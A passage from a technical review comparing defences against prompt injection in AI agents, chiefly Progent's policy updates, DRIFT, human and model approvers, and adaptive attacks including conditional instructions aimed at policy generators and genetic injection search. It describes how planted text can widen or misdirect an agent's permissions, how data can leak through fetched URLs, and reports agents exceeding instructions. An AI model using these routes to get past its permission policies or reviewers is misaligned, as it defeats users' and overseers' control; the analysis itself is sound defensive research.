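Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. The set of calls that the task policy allows can shrink automatically but can grow only with the approver's consent. If P₀ is the first policy and P₁ to Pₙ are its successors, and the approver has accepted no expansion, then

A(Pₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ A(P₁) ⊆ A(P₀)

Even if an attacker dictates every word of a candidate policy, the agent gains no new permission until the approver agrees. This guarantee is an advantage over trusting the rewriting model, but several kinds of harm remain possible.

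One is that P₀ was wrong. If the first policy allows payments to any account, a hijacked agent can steal without an update. The solver also accepts any rule that restricts payments to a single account as a narrowing, even if the account is the attacker's. Suppose the rewrite takes a planted account number for Apple's and limits `send_money` to it. Nobody has to approve this change. An honest agent that then tries to pay Apple will receive a refusal that explains which argument broke the rule, and it may "correct" the account to the attacker's. (This is an inference, not a reported attack. Shi and colleagues rule it out in their example by assuming that `get_recipient` is a trusted source that returns only an account number in a fixed format.)

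Another comes from the approver's own decisions. Once the approver accepts an expansion P₂, later policies only have to stay within A(P₂). Suppose Alice's email requires one Slack message to Bob and the approver accepts a rule that allows messages to anyone. A later update could then restrict messages to a recipient the attacker chose, and the solver would classify it as a narrowing.

A permission can also outlast its purpose. Progent's language has no way to allow a call only once, so the agent can keep messaging Bob after sending the message Alice wanted, until another update removes the rule. *Always-On Agents* uses the term "privilege drift" for permissions granted for one purpose that silently come to cover another.

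The strict baseline also has a drawback for benign tasks. If an update removes Bob from the list of recipients and the agent later needs to send him something, restoring him counts as an expansion, even though the first policy allowed him.

Finally, a hijacked agent can do harm with calls that the policy allows. A $50 limit on each payment doesn't stop it from paying $50 twenty times. If the policy lets it read the inbox and edit a document that outsiders can open, it can copy the inbox into the document. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product over equally valid choices.

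### What updates did with different policy models

The August 2025 version of the Progent paper shows how much the results of policy updates depend on the model that writes them. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the acting agent in every test on AgentDojo and tried six models as the policy generator, each with and without updates. They accepted every update automatically, so no approver corrected the models' judgement. Without any defence, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks and 41.2% of attacks succeeded.

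| Policy generator | Utility, fixed policy | Utility, with updates | Attack success, fixed policy | Attack success, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 76.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% | 76.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.9% | 63.9% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.8% | 64.9% | 2.5% | 13.8% |

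(Some of the overall figures for Claude, Llama and Qwen are arithmetic from the paper's rates for the four AgentDojo settings.)

With GPT-4o, policy updates raised utility in Slack from 61.9% to 90.5% (13 to 19 of 21 tasks) because they allowed calls that nobody could have inferred from the request. Utility in the other three settings combined did not improve. In banking, updates with the same model reduced attack success from 9.7% to 2.8% (14 to 4 of 144 attacks). Some banking requests gave few details, so the first policies were too broad, and the updates narrowed them.

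The four weaker models gained little from updates and lost much of their protection. With Llama, the agent completed three more tasks out of 97, while successful attacks rose from 13 to 122 out of 629.

When the models' first policies were not updated, attack success was between 2.1% and 4.0% for all six models, and lowest for Llama. A weak model can apparently write a safe policy when it reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, but its policy can become unsafe when it rewrites it after reading outside data. This is clearest in the Slack results, where no attack succeeded under any model's policies until updates were allowed. Attack success then ranged from 1% for GPT-4o and Claude to 35% for Llama.

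Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker models use incorrect information in their updates or are more easily manipulated by injected text. The experiment can't show how much each contributes. They recommend stronger models, but a developer has a reason to choose a faster one, because updates took 7.2 of the 13.25 seconds that an average task lasted, more than the agent's own work and the first policy combined. Shi and colleagues propose training a small model to write policies, but they haven't built one.

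Each combination ran only once, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The improvement with GPT-4o is a drop from 24 successful attacks to 14.

The attack success rate also leaves out permissions that the agent had but didn't use. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that evaluations cover both what agents do and the "unauthorized effects that remain enabled". If an update lets the agent pay an attacker and the agent ignores the injection, the test counts the attack as a failure, even though the policy would have allowed the payment. Progent's automatically accepted expansions would probably do far worse in Tiffany and colleagues' worst-case test, which assumes that any rule written from text an attacker can influence allows everything.

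### Later results and newer models

The current version of the Progent paper adds the approver and uses a solver to compare policies. The formal guarantee can't explain that version's lower attack success rate on ASB, because the approver accepted every expansion in the ASB runs.

The AgentDojo results of the two versions aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues later excluded two attack goals from the travel setting that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could just change it. They also corrected the scoring of a Slack goal for which the benchmark counted a blocked call as a successful attack. Both changes are reasonable, but 8 of the 14 attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o in August were in the travel setting, so removing some of that setting's attacks could lower the overall attack success rate without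 any improvement in Progent.

The current version adds tests with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. There appears to be no published test of Progent's updates with a 2026 model. The difference between the strong and weak models in August suggests that newer models would distinguish honest content from planted instructions more reliably, but it is unknown by how much.

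### DRIFT

DRIFT also revises its rules during a task, but only when the agent tries something outside its plan. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and writes a list of the functions the task should need, in order. It also writes a checklist of each function's arguments and where their values should come from. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist would stop an injection that keeps the booking function but changes the route.

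If the agent proposes a function that isn't next in the plan, DRIFT handles it according to its type:

- A model classifies the function as "read" if it only accesses data, "write" if it changes data, or "execute" if it interacts with third parties, as sending an email does.
- DRIFT approves read functions automatically.
- For write and execute functions, a model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If it says yes, DRIFT allows the call and adds the function to the plan and the checklist.
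- If the model says no, the user decides. In the experiments, this counted as a refusal.

Another model, the injection isolator, reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary code then masks them before the result enters the agent's memory. Li and colleagues do this because an injection left in memory can influence later steps, including policy updates. They criticize Progent for leaving injections in memory.

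The model that judges a departure from the plan doesn't read tool results. It receives the user's request, the original plan and the functions called so far. Hostile text can therefore influence it only through the agent's choice of calls. But the judging model also can't check whether Alice's email really asked for a Slack message. It has to decide whether one seems plausible for a request to follow Alice's instructions. The printed format for a plan is a list of function names. If the model sees only such lists, a message to Bob and a message to the attacker look the same to it. (This last point is an inference from the printed prompts.)

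On six AgentDojo tasks in which the agent must read an outside text to learn what to do, agents using GPT-4o-mini completed 25.7% without a defence and 17.8% with DRIFT. They completed none with CaMeL, which fixes the order of steps and the flow of data before the agent reads anything.

Li and colleagues also added DRIFT's parts one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Utility | Attack success |
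|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with updates | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan with updates and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Updates recovered about three quarters of the utility lost under the fixed plan, but the attack success rate more than doubled. The isolator lowered that rate again. Part of the reduction may be unrelated to updates, since the isolator can also stop attacks that only change the agent's final answer, which rules on tool calls can't stop.

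In Li and colleagues' comparison, DRIFT and Progent performed similarly with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 1.7% of attacks succeeded against DRIFT and 2.2% against Progent, and on ASB, 8.5% and 8.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT did much better, with attack success rates of 1.4% to Progent's 9.4% on AgentDojo and 4.8% to 15.8% on ASB. Li and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's simpler questions, since classifying a function or answering yes or no is easier than deciding what a new policy should say. This fits Progent's own results, in which weak models wrote reasonable first policies but poor updates.

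The comparison probably overstates the advantage of DRIFT's update method, because DRIFT's total includes the isolator and Progent has no equivalent. Without the isolator, DRIFT's AgentDojo figure was 5.4%, much closer to Progent's 9.4%. The figures also come from different calculations. DRIFT's overall rates are averages of the four AgentDojo settings, while Progent's GPT-4o figures match those in its own paper, which pool all tasks. DRIFT's rates for the office workspace fit a set of 560 attacks, while those for the undefended agents fit 240. (These are inferences from the printed percentages.)

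*AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark of open-ended tasks, on which Li and colleagues found that every defence did poorly with GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT was more stable than Progent in both utility and security, but the paper describes all current defences as falling far short of what real deployment would require.

### Does DRIFT lack Progent's guarantee?

Shi and colleagues claim that DRIFT has no guarantee comparable to monotonic confinement. Taken literally, this is correct, because DRIFT doesn't check whether its new rules allow only calls that the old ones did, and it adds a function to the plan after a single approval from a model. Li and colleagues describe the component that checks calls against the plan as a language model, so it isn't clear that DRIFT's enforcement is fully deterministic.

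However, a solver would add little when DRIFT decides whether to approve an update. DRIFT considers an update only when the agent has proposed a call outside the plan, so approving the call always expands what the agent may do. A solver could limit the expansion, for example by ensuring that approval of a message to Bob doesn't allow messages to arbitrary recipients.

DRIFT's automatic approval of read functions is a bigger gap. Fetching a web page looks like reading, so a hijacked agent could leak data by putting it in a web address, and no approver would check the call. Progent would send a new permission of this kind to its approver unless its generic policy already allowed the tool. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, the generic policy allowed many read-only tools from the start, so the two systems differed less there than their designs suggest.

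Progent's guarantee also depends on its approver. If the approver accepts everything, as in most of the published runs, the set of allowed calls can grow at every update. DRIFT's update step may then be safer, because the model that approves DRIFT's wider rules hasn't read the attacker's text.

Progent's guarantee is valuable when a developer assigns a person or a fixed rule to decide on expansions, because no expansion of the task policy then takes effect without that decision. DRIFT asks the user only about calls its model has rejected, so a call the model wrongly approves never reaches a person.

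## Approving a wider policy

Progent's solver can prove that an update allows a call the old policy blocked, but it can't determine whether the user would want that call. After the agent has read Alice's email, an update might add a rule that allows the Slack message she asked for, or one that allows emailing her inbox to a stranger. The solver flags either rule as an expansion, and the approver has to judge whether Alice would want it.

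### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the policy generator reads Alice's email and proposes this rule:

```
allow send_money when { recipient == "B" and amount <= 80 }
```

The approver can read the new permission in the rule and see an example of it in the solver's counterexample, such as a payment of $80 to account B. Neither shows why the agent should pay B, so the approver also needs to know which text prompted the rule and who wrote it.

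| What prompted the rule | Who wrote it | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks the user to refund Bob for a dinner | Alice | Approve if B is Bob's account |
| A message that Alice forwarded asks for a payment | A supplier the user may not know | Check with Alice |
| A comment on a web page that the email links to asks for a payment | Anyone | Refuse |

The solver gives the same result in all three cases.

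The model that rewrote the policy can easily show the approver the text that prompted the change, because it has just read it, but establishing who wrote that text is harder. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent can't reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones, so a model's claim that Alice asked for the payment is weak evidence. It would be safer for the mail tool's code to record the sender and pass that record to the approver separately, though this is an inference, not a published design. The sender field would still cover the whole message, so if Alice's message included text from a supplier, the record would attribute that text to her.

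Progent's approver prompts the user on the command line by default. Developers can build their own interface, so they largely determine what a request shows.

### Progent's four settings

Shi and colleagues compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy generator. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
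|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny all expansions | Take effect | Never take effect | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all expansions | Take effect | Take effect | 1.0% |
| Human review | Take effect | Take effect if the reviewer agrees | 0% |

Few attacks succeeded even when every expansion was approved, because the approver receives only what the policy generator proposes, and GPT-4o seldom proposed what an attacker wanted. The first policy stopped most attacks, and later narrowings stopped more. The deny-all setting differs from the fixed policy only in applying narrowings, so narrowings account for the whole drop in attack success from 2.5% to below 1.0%. Accepting expansions let slightly more attacks succeed than denying them, but agents completed more tasks than under the fixed policy. All these differences are small, since 1.0% is about six attacks.

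The 1.0% therefore mostly reflects GPT-4o's judgement. Weaker policy generators let far more attacks through in the August 2025 tests, which also accepted every update. The benchmark's injections address the agent and aren't designed to influence the policy generator.

Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that human approval would take users little effort. However, Progent counts an update that leaves the policy unchanged as a narrowing, which may inflate the other 94%. AgentDojo's tasks are also short. At the same rate, a task with 50 updates would produce three approval requests. The rate could easily be higher, because a long task that involves many applications is more likely to need something the first policy didn't allow.

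The 0% result for human review came from a simulated user. Shi and colleagues assumed a person with strong security awareness, who never grants `send_money` without restricting the recipient and who rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address. The simulated reviewer therefore knows which addresses are malicious, which a real user couldn't tell from an account number alone. The reviewer also checked the first policy and removed unsuitable rules, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing expansions. It suggests that a well-informed reviewer could have stopped every attack in the benchmark, but it is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

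### How people answer permission requests

Coding agents provide better evidence about ordinary users, because many of these agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

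A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

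The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making automated review its default. But the decline over a session is a good reason to use Progent's solver, because users then don't have to approve changes that narrow the policy and have fewer prompts to get used to.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

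Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey can't show what causes the gap, but warnings alone seem unlikely to make users as alert as the reviewer in Progent's experiment.

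For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access. That preference is reasonable for local files but less so for web pages, because fetching them can leak data.

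The study closest to an approver's job is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under one of three arrangements:

- The participant approved or denied every action.
- A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant.
- The participant wrote four standing rules in advance, which allowed actions, blocked them or required approval.

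The model referred ten of the 18 actions to participants for approval, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Salerno and colleagues report that, among the 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. They also report that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked, so flagging the right actions was evidently not enough to make people refuse them.

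### Models as approvers

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by having a model make the approval decisions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it must request approval before acting outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature leaves these limits unchanged and has a separate agent review the requests instead of the user.

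*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of an automated reviewer inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. The reviewer received 720 of them and approved 713. In synthetic tests, it refused 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection led an agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions. Testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

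Models can do better than inattentive people at judging actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's classifier, a model that judges proposed actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version did worse on harder cases, allowing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It could, for example, treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. An approver of policy expansions must likewise judge whether something the user said covers the particular permission.

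#### Reading the attacker's text twice

A model approver that reads the same untrusted text as the policy generator can be misled in the same way. For example, a planted invoice might lead the generator to mistake an attacker's account for Apple's. If the approver reads that invoice to check the new rule, it must use the same false evidence to judge whose account it is.

The benefit of a second model depends on how often both models fail on the same attacks. If each wrongly accepted a hypothetical 5% of attacks and the failures were independent, both would accept only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the text that fooled the generator always fooled the approver too, 5% would still get through. Using a different model with a stricter prompt might reduce the overlap, but nobody can assume independence when an attacker writes text that both models read.

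Anthropic addresses this by limiting its classifier to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier doesn't see tool results, which can contain injections, or the agent's own messages, which might persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic reports that adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. However, the restriction also removes information about sources. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

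That cost is higher for policy expansions, because the reason for one usually lies in the text that the classifier can't read. DRIFT's judging model, which doesn't read tool results either, has the same blind spot. A compromise would be for ordinary code to supply a few facts in fixed formats, such as the sender's verified address and whether the proposed recipient appears in that sender's message. The approver would then know where the request came from without reading free text. (This is a suggestion, not a published design.)

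Measured protection also depends heavily on the acting agent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's three models with automated review, but an average of only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approver works. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

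### Remedies compared

Per-tool approval rules remove some decisions from both people and models. Progent lets a user set policy expansions to be approved automatically for tools that only read trusted local data and to require confirmation for all other tools. Ordinary code applies the rule, so injected text can't change how it is applied, and the user gets fewer requests. Such rules work for tools whose worst effects are mild, but they can't determine whether a payment is legitimate.

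Users also tend to write such rules too broadly. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Automatic approval should therefore exclude any tool that runs code. A program also shouldn't infer standing rules from past approvals, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

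Showing the source helps with the decisions that remain if the request also explains the effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, possibly because the changes give them something concrete to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to relevant earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. For example, it could show that the agent wants to upload a file just after copying salary data into it.

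Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command whose danger was visible on the screen. Showing the source is therefore a poor defence by itself, especially late in a long session, since it helps only people who read it.

An expansion that lasts for one call limits the damage when the approver is wrong. Suppose the current policy is P and the approver accepts one exact call, c. The agent may then make any call in

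A(P) ∪ {c}

until it has made c, after which the set returns to A(P). The baseline for later updates stays at P, which avoids the problem of a harmful update passing as a narrowing of an earlier mistake. The enforcer would have to keep the exception outside Progent's rules and delete it after use. (This is an inference from the design.)

The drawback is the number of requests. A task that sends 30 different messages would need 30 approvals, which would encourage the habit that Anthropic measured. The enforcer could put all 30 exact calls in one request, but the user might then miss a wrong recipient among them.

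Denial by default is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require the approver to recognize an attack. It also gives a safe answer when the user has started a long task and left the computer. Anthropic's automated mode returns a refusal to the agent so that the agent can look for a safer method, and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. A coding agent often has another way to reach its goal, but there is no alternative when the task is to send Alice's Slack message.

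A sensible default would depend on the tool. The policy could expand automatically to allow tools that only search the user's own data. For messages and payments, the enforcer could block the call unless the user approves that exact call while seeing its source. Permission to run arbitrary code or delete data would need a new request from the user, which the policy generator could read without any text from the task.

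## Adaptive attacks on the policy generator

Progent's policy generator reads text from the task whenever it rewrites the rules, so an attacker who knows this can write injections that target the generator as well as the agent. The standard injections in AgentDojo and ASB target only the agent, and their designers didn't write them to beat any particular defence.

### Three steps instead of one

If an agent has no policy, an attacker only has to make it issue the tool call he wants. If a policy blocks that call, he needs three things to happen:

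1. The generator writes a new policy that allows the call (W).
2. The new policy takes effect (E).
3. The agent makes the call (C).

The probability that all three happen is

P(success) = P(W) × P(E | W) × P(C | W and E)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first factor measures how easily text from the task misleads the generator. The second depends on the approver, and is 1 if the approver accepts every expansion and 0 if it refuses them all. The third measures how readily the agent obeys an injection once nothing blocks the call.

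The formula applies only to calls that the policy blocks at first. If the policy already allows the call, the attacker only has to persuade the agent. Let q be the share of attacks that the policy allows from the start. Then

P(success) = q × P(C | already allowed) + (1 − q) × P(W) × P(E | W) × P(C | W and E)

where the last three factors now refer to the attacks that the policy blocks at first. A generator that writes broad rules makes q large, even if no attacker ever reaches it. A generator that believes what it reads during an update makes P(W) large.

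In an invented example, an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and the first policy blocks the attacker's call in all of them, so q is 0. The generator widens the policy in 100 attempts, and the approver accepts half of these expansions. Without a policy, the agent would have made the attacker's call in 200 of the 1,000 attempts.

The formula should use the agent's compliance rate in the 50 attempts in which the wider policy took effect. That rate could be 90% if the text that fooled the generator usually fools the agent too. Using the agent's average compliance rate of 20% instead gives a success rate of 1% (10% × 50% × 20%), which could be too low.

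| | Approver accepts half the expansions | Approver accepts every expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies in 20% of the attempts that get through | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent complies in 90% of the attempts that get through | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Either way, the success rate can't exceed 10%, because the generator widened the policy in only 100 attempts. So the generator still limits the damage, but it doesn't provide the additional protection that multiplying the averages suggests.

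### One text, two readers

The generator and the agent are likely to fail together. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o played both roles, and the policy-rewriting step received the same tool result as the agent. Suppose a planted invoice convinces GPT-4o that the user owes money to a certain account. As the generator, it adds the account to the policy, and as the agent, it proposes the payment, so the attacker needs only one false claim that GPT-4o believes.

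Progent rewrites the policy after the tool returns its result and before the agent chooses its next call. An attacker can therefore use a single email to obtain the permission and then prompt the agent to use it.

The generator and the agent still have different enough roles to make the attack somewhat harder. The generator is prompted to grant the least privilege that the task requires, while the agent is prompted to finish the task. An open request for new permissions might seem normal to a model whose job is to change permissions, but strange to an agent that is sorting email. An attacker can get around this with a conditional instruction that tells a model to do one thing if it is updating a policy and something else if it is not.

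An attack on a first policy works differently, because the generator writes it before the agent reads anything. The hostile text has to be in place when the user makes the request, for instance in a file name or a tool description. Another text can prompt the agent later, so the attacker can tailor each text to its reader. (These arguments are inferences from the published designs. None of the tests described below measures how often the two roles fail together.)

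### Progent's first adaptive tests

In the first version of the Progent paper, from April 2025, Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on Progent's policy updates, again using GPT-4o in both roles on AgentDojo. They added a further purpose to each of the benchmark's injections. One attack tried to stop the generator from updating the policy, another asked in general terms for wider rules, and the third asked the generator to allow the specific tools that the attacker's goal required. Every expansion of the policy took effect automatically.

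| Setting (number of attacks) | Standard injection | Stop updates | General request | Specific request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (144) | 4 (2.8%) | 0 (0.0%) | 18 (12.5%) | 2 (1.4%) |
| Slack (105) | 1 (1.0%) | 1 (1.0%) | 2 (1.9%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| Travel (140) | 8 (5.7%) | 5 (3.6%) | 0 (0.0%) | 14 (10.0%) |
| Workspace (240) | 1 (0.4%) | 2 (0.8%) | 5 (2.1%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| All (629) | 14 (2.2%) | 8 (1.3%) | 25 (4.0%) | 16 (2.5%) |

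(The counts are arithmetic from the paper's percentages.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that the attacks increase the success rate only marginally. That is fair for the overall figure when compared with an undefended agent, against which 41.2% of attacks succeeded. Even the most effective adaptive attack succeeded against Progent about a tenth as often.

It doesn't fit the banking result. The general request raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 18, too large a rise to dismiss as chance even though each combination ran only once. Banking is also where a successful attack can cost the user money directly.

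The general request also cancelled the security benefit of updating the policy. When GPT-4o wrote a policy and never changed it, 24 of the 629 standard injections succeeded, 14 of them in banking. With updates and the general request, 25 succeeded, 18 of them in banking. When there was no attack, updates did help the agent complete 14 of the 16 banking tasks instead of 12. But a developer who expects attackers to know about the updates can't count on updates to improve security.

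The travel result is weaker evidence because a rise from 8 to 14 out of 140 could be chance, and the travel setting still included the two hotel goals that Shi and colleagues later removed.

The attack meant to stop policy updates seems not to have stopped them. If it had worked in banking, the policies would have stayed as broad as the fixed ones, and successes should have risen from 4 towards 14, but they fell to zero. One likely reason is that the tool result never reaches the model that decides whether to update. The extra text may also have made the agent more suspicious of the injection. A test that records only whether the whole attack succeeded can't distinguish between these explanations.

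Oddly, the general request worked best in banking and the specific one in travel, though one would expect naming the right tools to help everywhere. An attacker who knew which version suited each setting would have succeeded 39 times out of 629, or 6.2%. This figure is somewhat high, because picking the best of several single runs also favors lucky ones. But real attackers do choose the version that works, and the average for any one version doesn't account for this.

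These were weak attacks by the standards of the field. Shi and colleagues wrote each addition by hand and did not revise it after seeing the results. They tested only GPT-4o as the generator, although their other experiments showed that weaker generators let through far more of the standard injections. The results show that Progent resisted a few reasonable first tries, though one of them more than quadrupled banking losses.

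### The current version's tests

In the current version of the Progent paper, Shi and colleagues kept the general request and replaced the other two attacks. One replacement, based on published work on defeating models that screen text for injections, is a conditional instruction aimed at a model that updates policies. The other is AgentVigil, an automated red-teaming method that searches for working attacks instead of relying on fixed text.

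The conditional instruction is a better choice than the attack it replaces because it explicitly targets the generator and can give the agent a different message. The automated search is also better than the attack it replaces, because it can find phrasings that a researcher wouldn't think of and use failed attempts to improve later ones.

Shi and colleagues again describe the increase in attack success as marginal. How informative this result is for AgentVigil depends on how many attempts the search had for each goal and what it counted as progress, and their description of the attack gives neither. If the search was rewarded only when the attacker's final call went through, it may have abandoned text that widens the policy but doesn't get the agent to make that call, which is the text that would be most useful in combination with another injection.

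The approver also accepted every expansion in these tests, to simulate a user who consistently makes risky decisions. This demanding choice makes P(E | W) equal to 1. If the approver refused every expansion, the attacker could use only the calls that the policy already allowed.

### Searching for attacks on a fixed policy

A developer can also keep the generator away from hostile text by never updating the policy. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, tested one such defence, CoDA, against a search with a stated budget.

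CoDA works with diffusion language models. Most language models write one token (a word or part of one) after another, while a diffusion model starts with a noisy sequence and refines all of it over several passes. On each pass, CoDA finds the tool name and the sensitive arguments in the draft and rules out values that the policy doesn't permit. It therefore enforces the policy before the tool call is complete.

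GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a policy for every AgentDojo task. They saw the user's request, the tool descriptions and a list of available constraints, and chose which tools to allow and which constraints to apply. Ordinary code worked out the permitted values, such as recipients. No injection or tool output reached these models, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker could subvert a generator. It measures how often the rules are too broad (q above).

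The attack was a genetic search, which improves a set of candidate injections over several generations:

1. The search starts with known injection templates and runs the defended agent on each.
2. A critic model reads the record of each run and explains why the attempt fell short.
3. The search keeps the most promising injections and rewrites them using the critic's feedback.
4. It repeats the cycle until an injection succeeds or the search reaches a limit.

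The limit was 100 different injections for each pair of user task and attacker goal. However, the printed default settings allow six generations of eight candidates, with three survivors carried over each time. If the first generation also had eight candidates, the search would stop after at most 33 different injections (8 + 5 × 5). The search may therefore have tried far fewer than 100 injections per pair.

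The table gives attack success in the banking setting when the agent ran on DiffusionGemma, the more capable of the two open models tested.

| Policy | Fixed injections | Injections found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 77.8% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| Written by Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Drafted by a model and revised with human checks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

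The first row shows that testing with a fixed set of injections can greatly understate an agent's vulnerability. Fewer than 10% of the fixed attacks succeeded, but more than 75% did once the attacker could revise the text. In the Slack setting, the attack success rate against the undefended agent rose from 5.3% to 95.2%.

For the model-written policies, the rate rose from about 1% to roughly 10%. The policies were the same under both kinds of attack, so none of the increase came from corrupting the rules. The search found text that made the agent use permissions the rules had already granted.

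A simpler guardrail, in which another model judges the agent's behaviour, let through 6.3% of the searched attacks in banking, fewer than any of the three sets of model-written policies did. Cardei and colleagues argue that CoDA's protection doesn't depend on recognizing an injection, as a guardrail's does. They are right, but in banking the deterministic enforcer correctly applied rules that allowed the theft.

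#### Why banking was the weak point

The likely cause is how CoDA handles a value that the user's request doesn't contain. The banking constraint restricts recipients to those stated in the request or matched against trusted account records. If no permitted recipient can be found, the constraint no longer applies. So if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the policy would allow payments to anyone. The travel and workspace constraints instead block an action until the agent has obtained a permitted value from an approved tool.

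This explanation is an inference from the published descriptions, but the results fit it. With DiffusionGemma as the agent, the search broke none of the model-written policies in travel or workspace. The human-checked policies, which had the same constraints available, also stopped every attack in banking. Under attack, the agent completed less of its banking work with these policies (44.4%) than with the model-written ones (50.7% to 54.9%). Cardei and colleagues revised some of the human-checked policies after seeing development results, and treat them as an upper bound, not as something a developer could deploy.

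The 0% attack success rates outside banking are also uncertain. The printed percentages for the model-written policies fit samples of 27 attacks in Slack, 24 in workspace and 35 in travel, compared with all 144 in banking. If each attack had a 10% chance of success, 27 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time. The data therefore don't rule out rates near banking's in the other settings. Cardei and colleagues write that the attack success rate stayed at 0% outside banking, but their results for the other agent model, LLaDA-2 Mini, include a 3.7% rate in Slack for two of the three policy writers, apparently one attack out of 27.

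They also describe policy-constrained agents as secure by construction, even against an adaptive attacker, but this holds only if the policy itself is sound. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rules could steer the agent among the actions the rules allow, which in banking sometimes included the theft.

#### What the result means for other designs

Cardei and colleagues give Conseca as an example of a defence that remains exposed because a model writes and enforces the policy while the agent runs. They cite Nasr and colleagues, whose optimized attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested. The criticism doesn't fit Conseca's prototype well, because its generator never reads email bodies and ordinary code enforces its rules. It applies better to Progent's updates and to products in which a model judges each call after reading the conversation.

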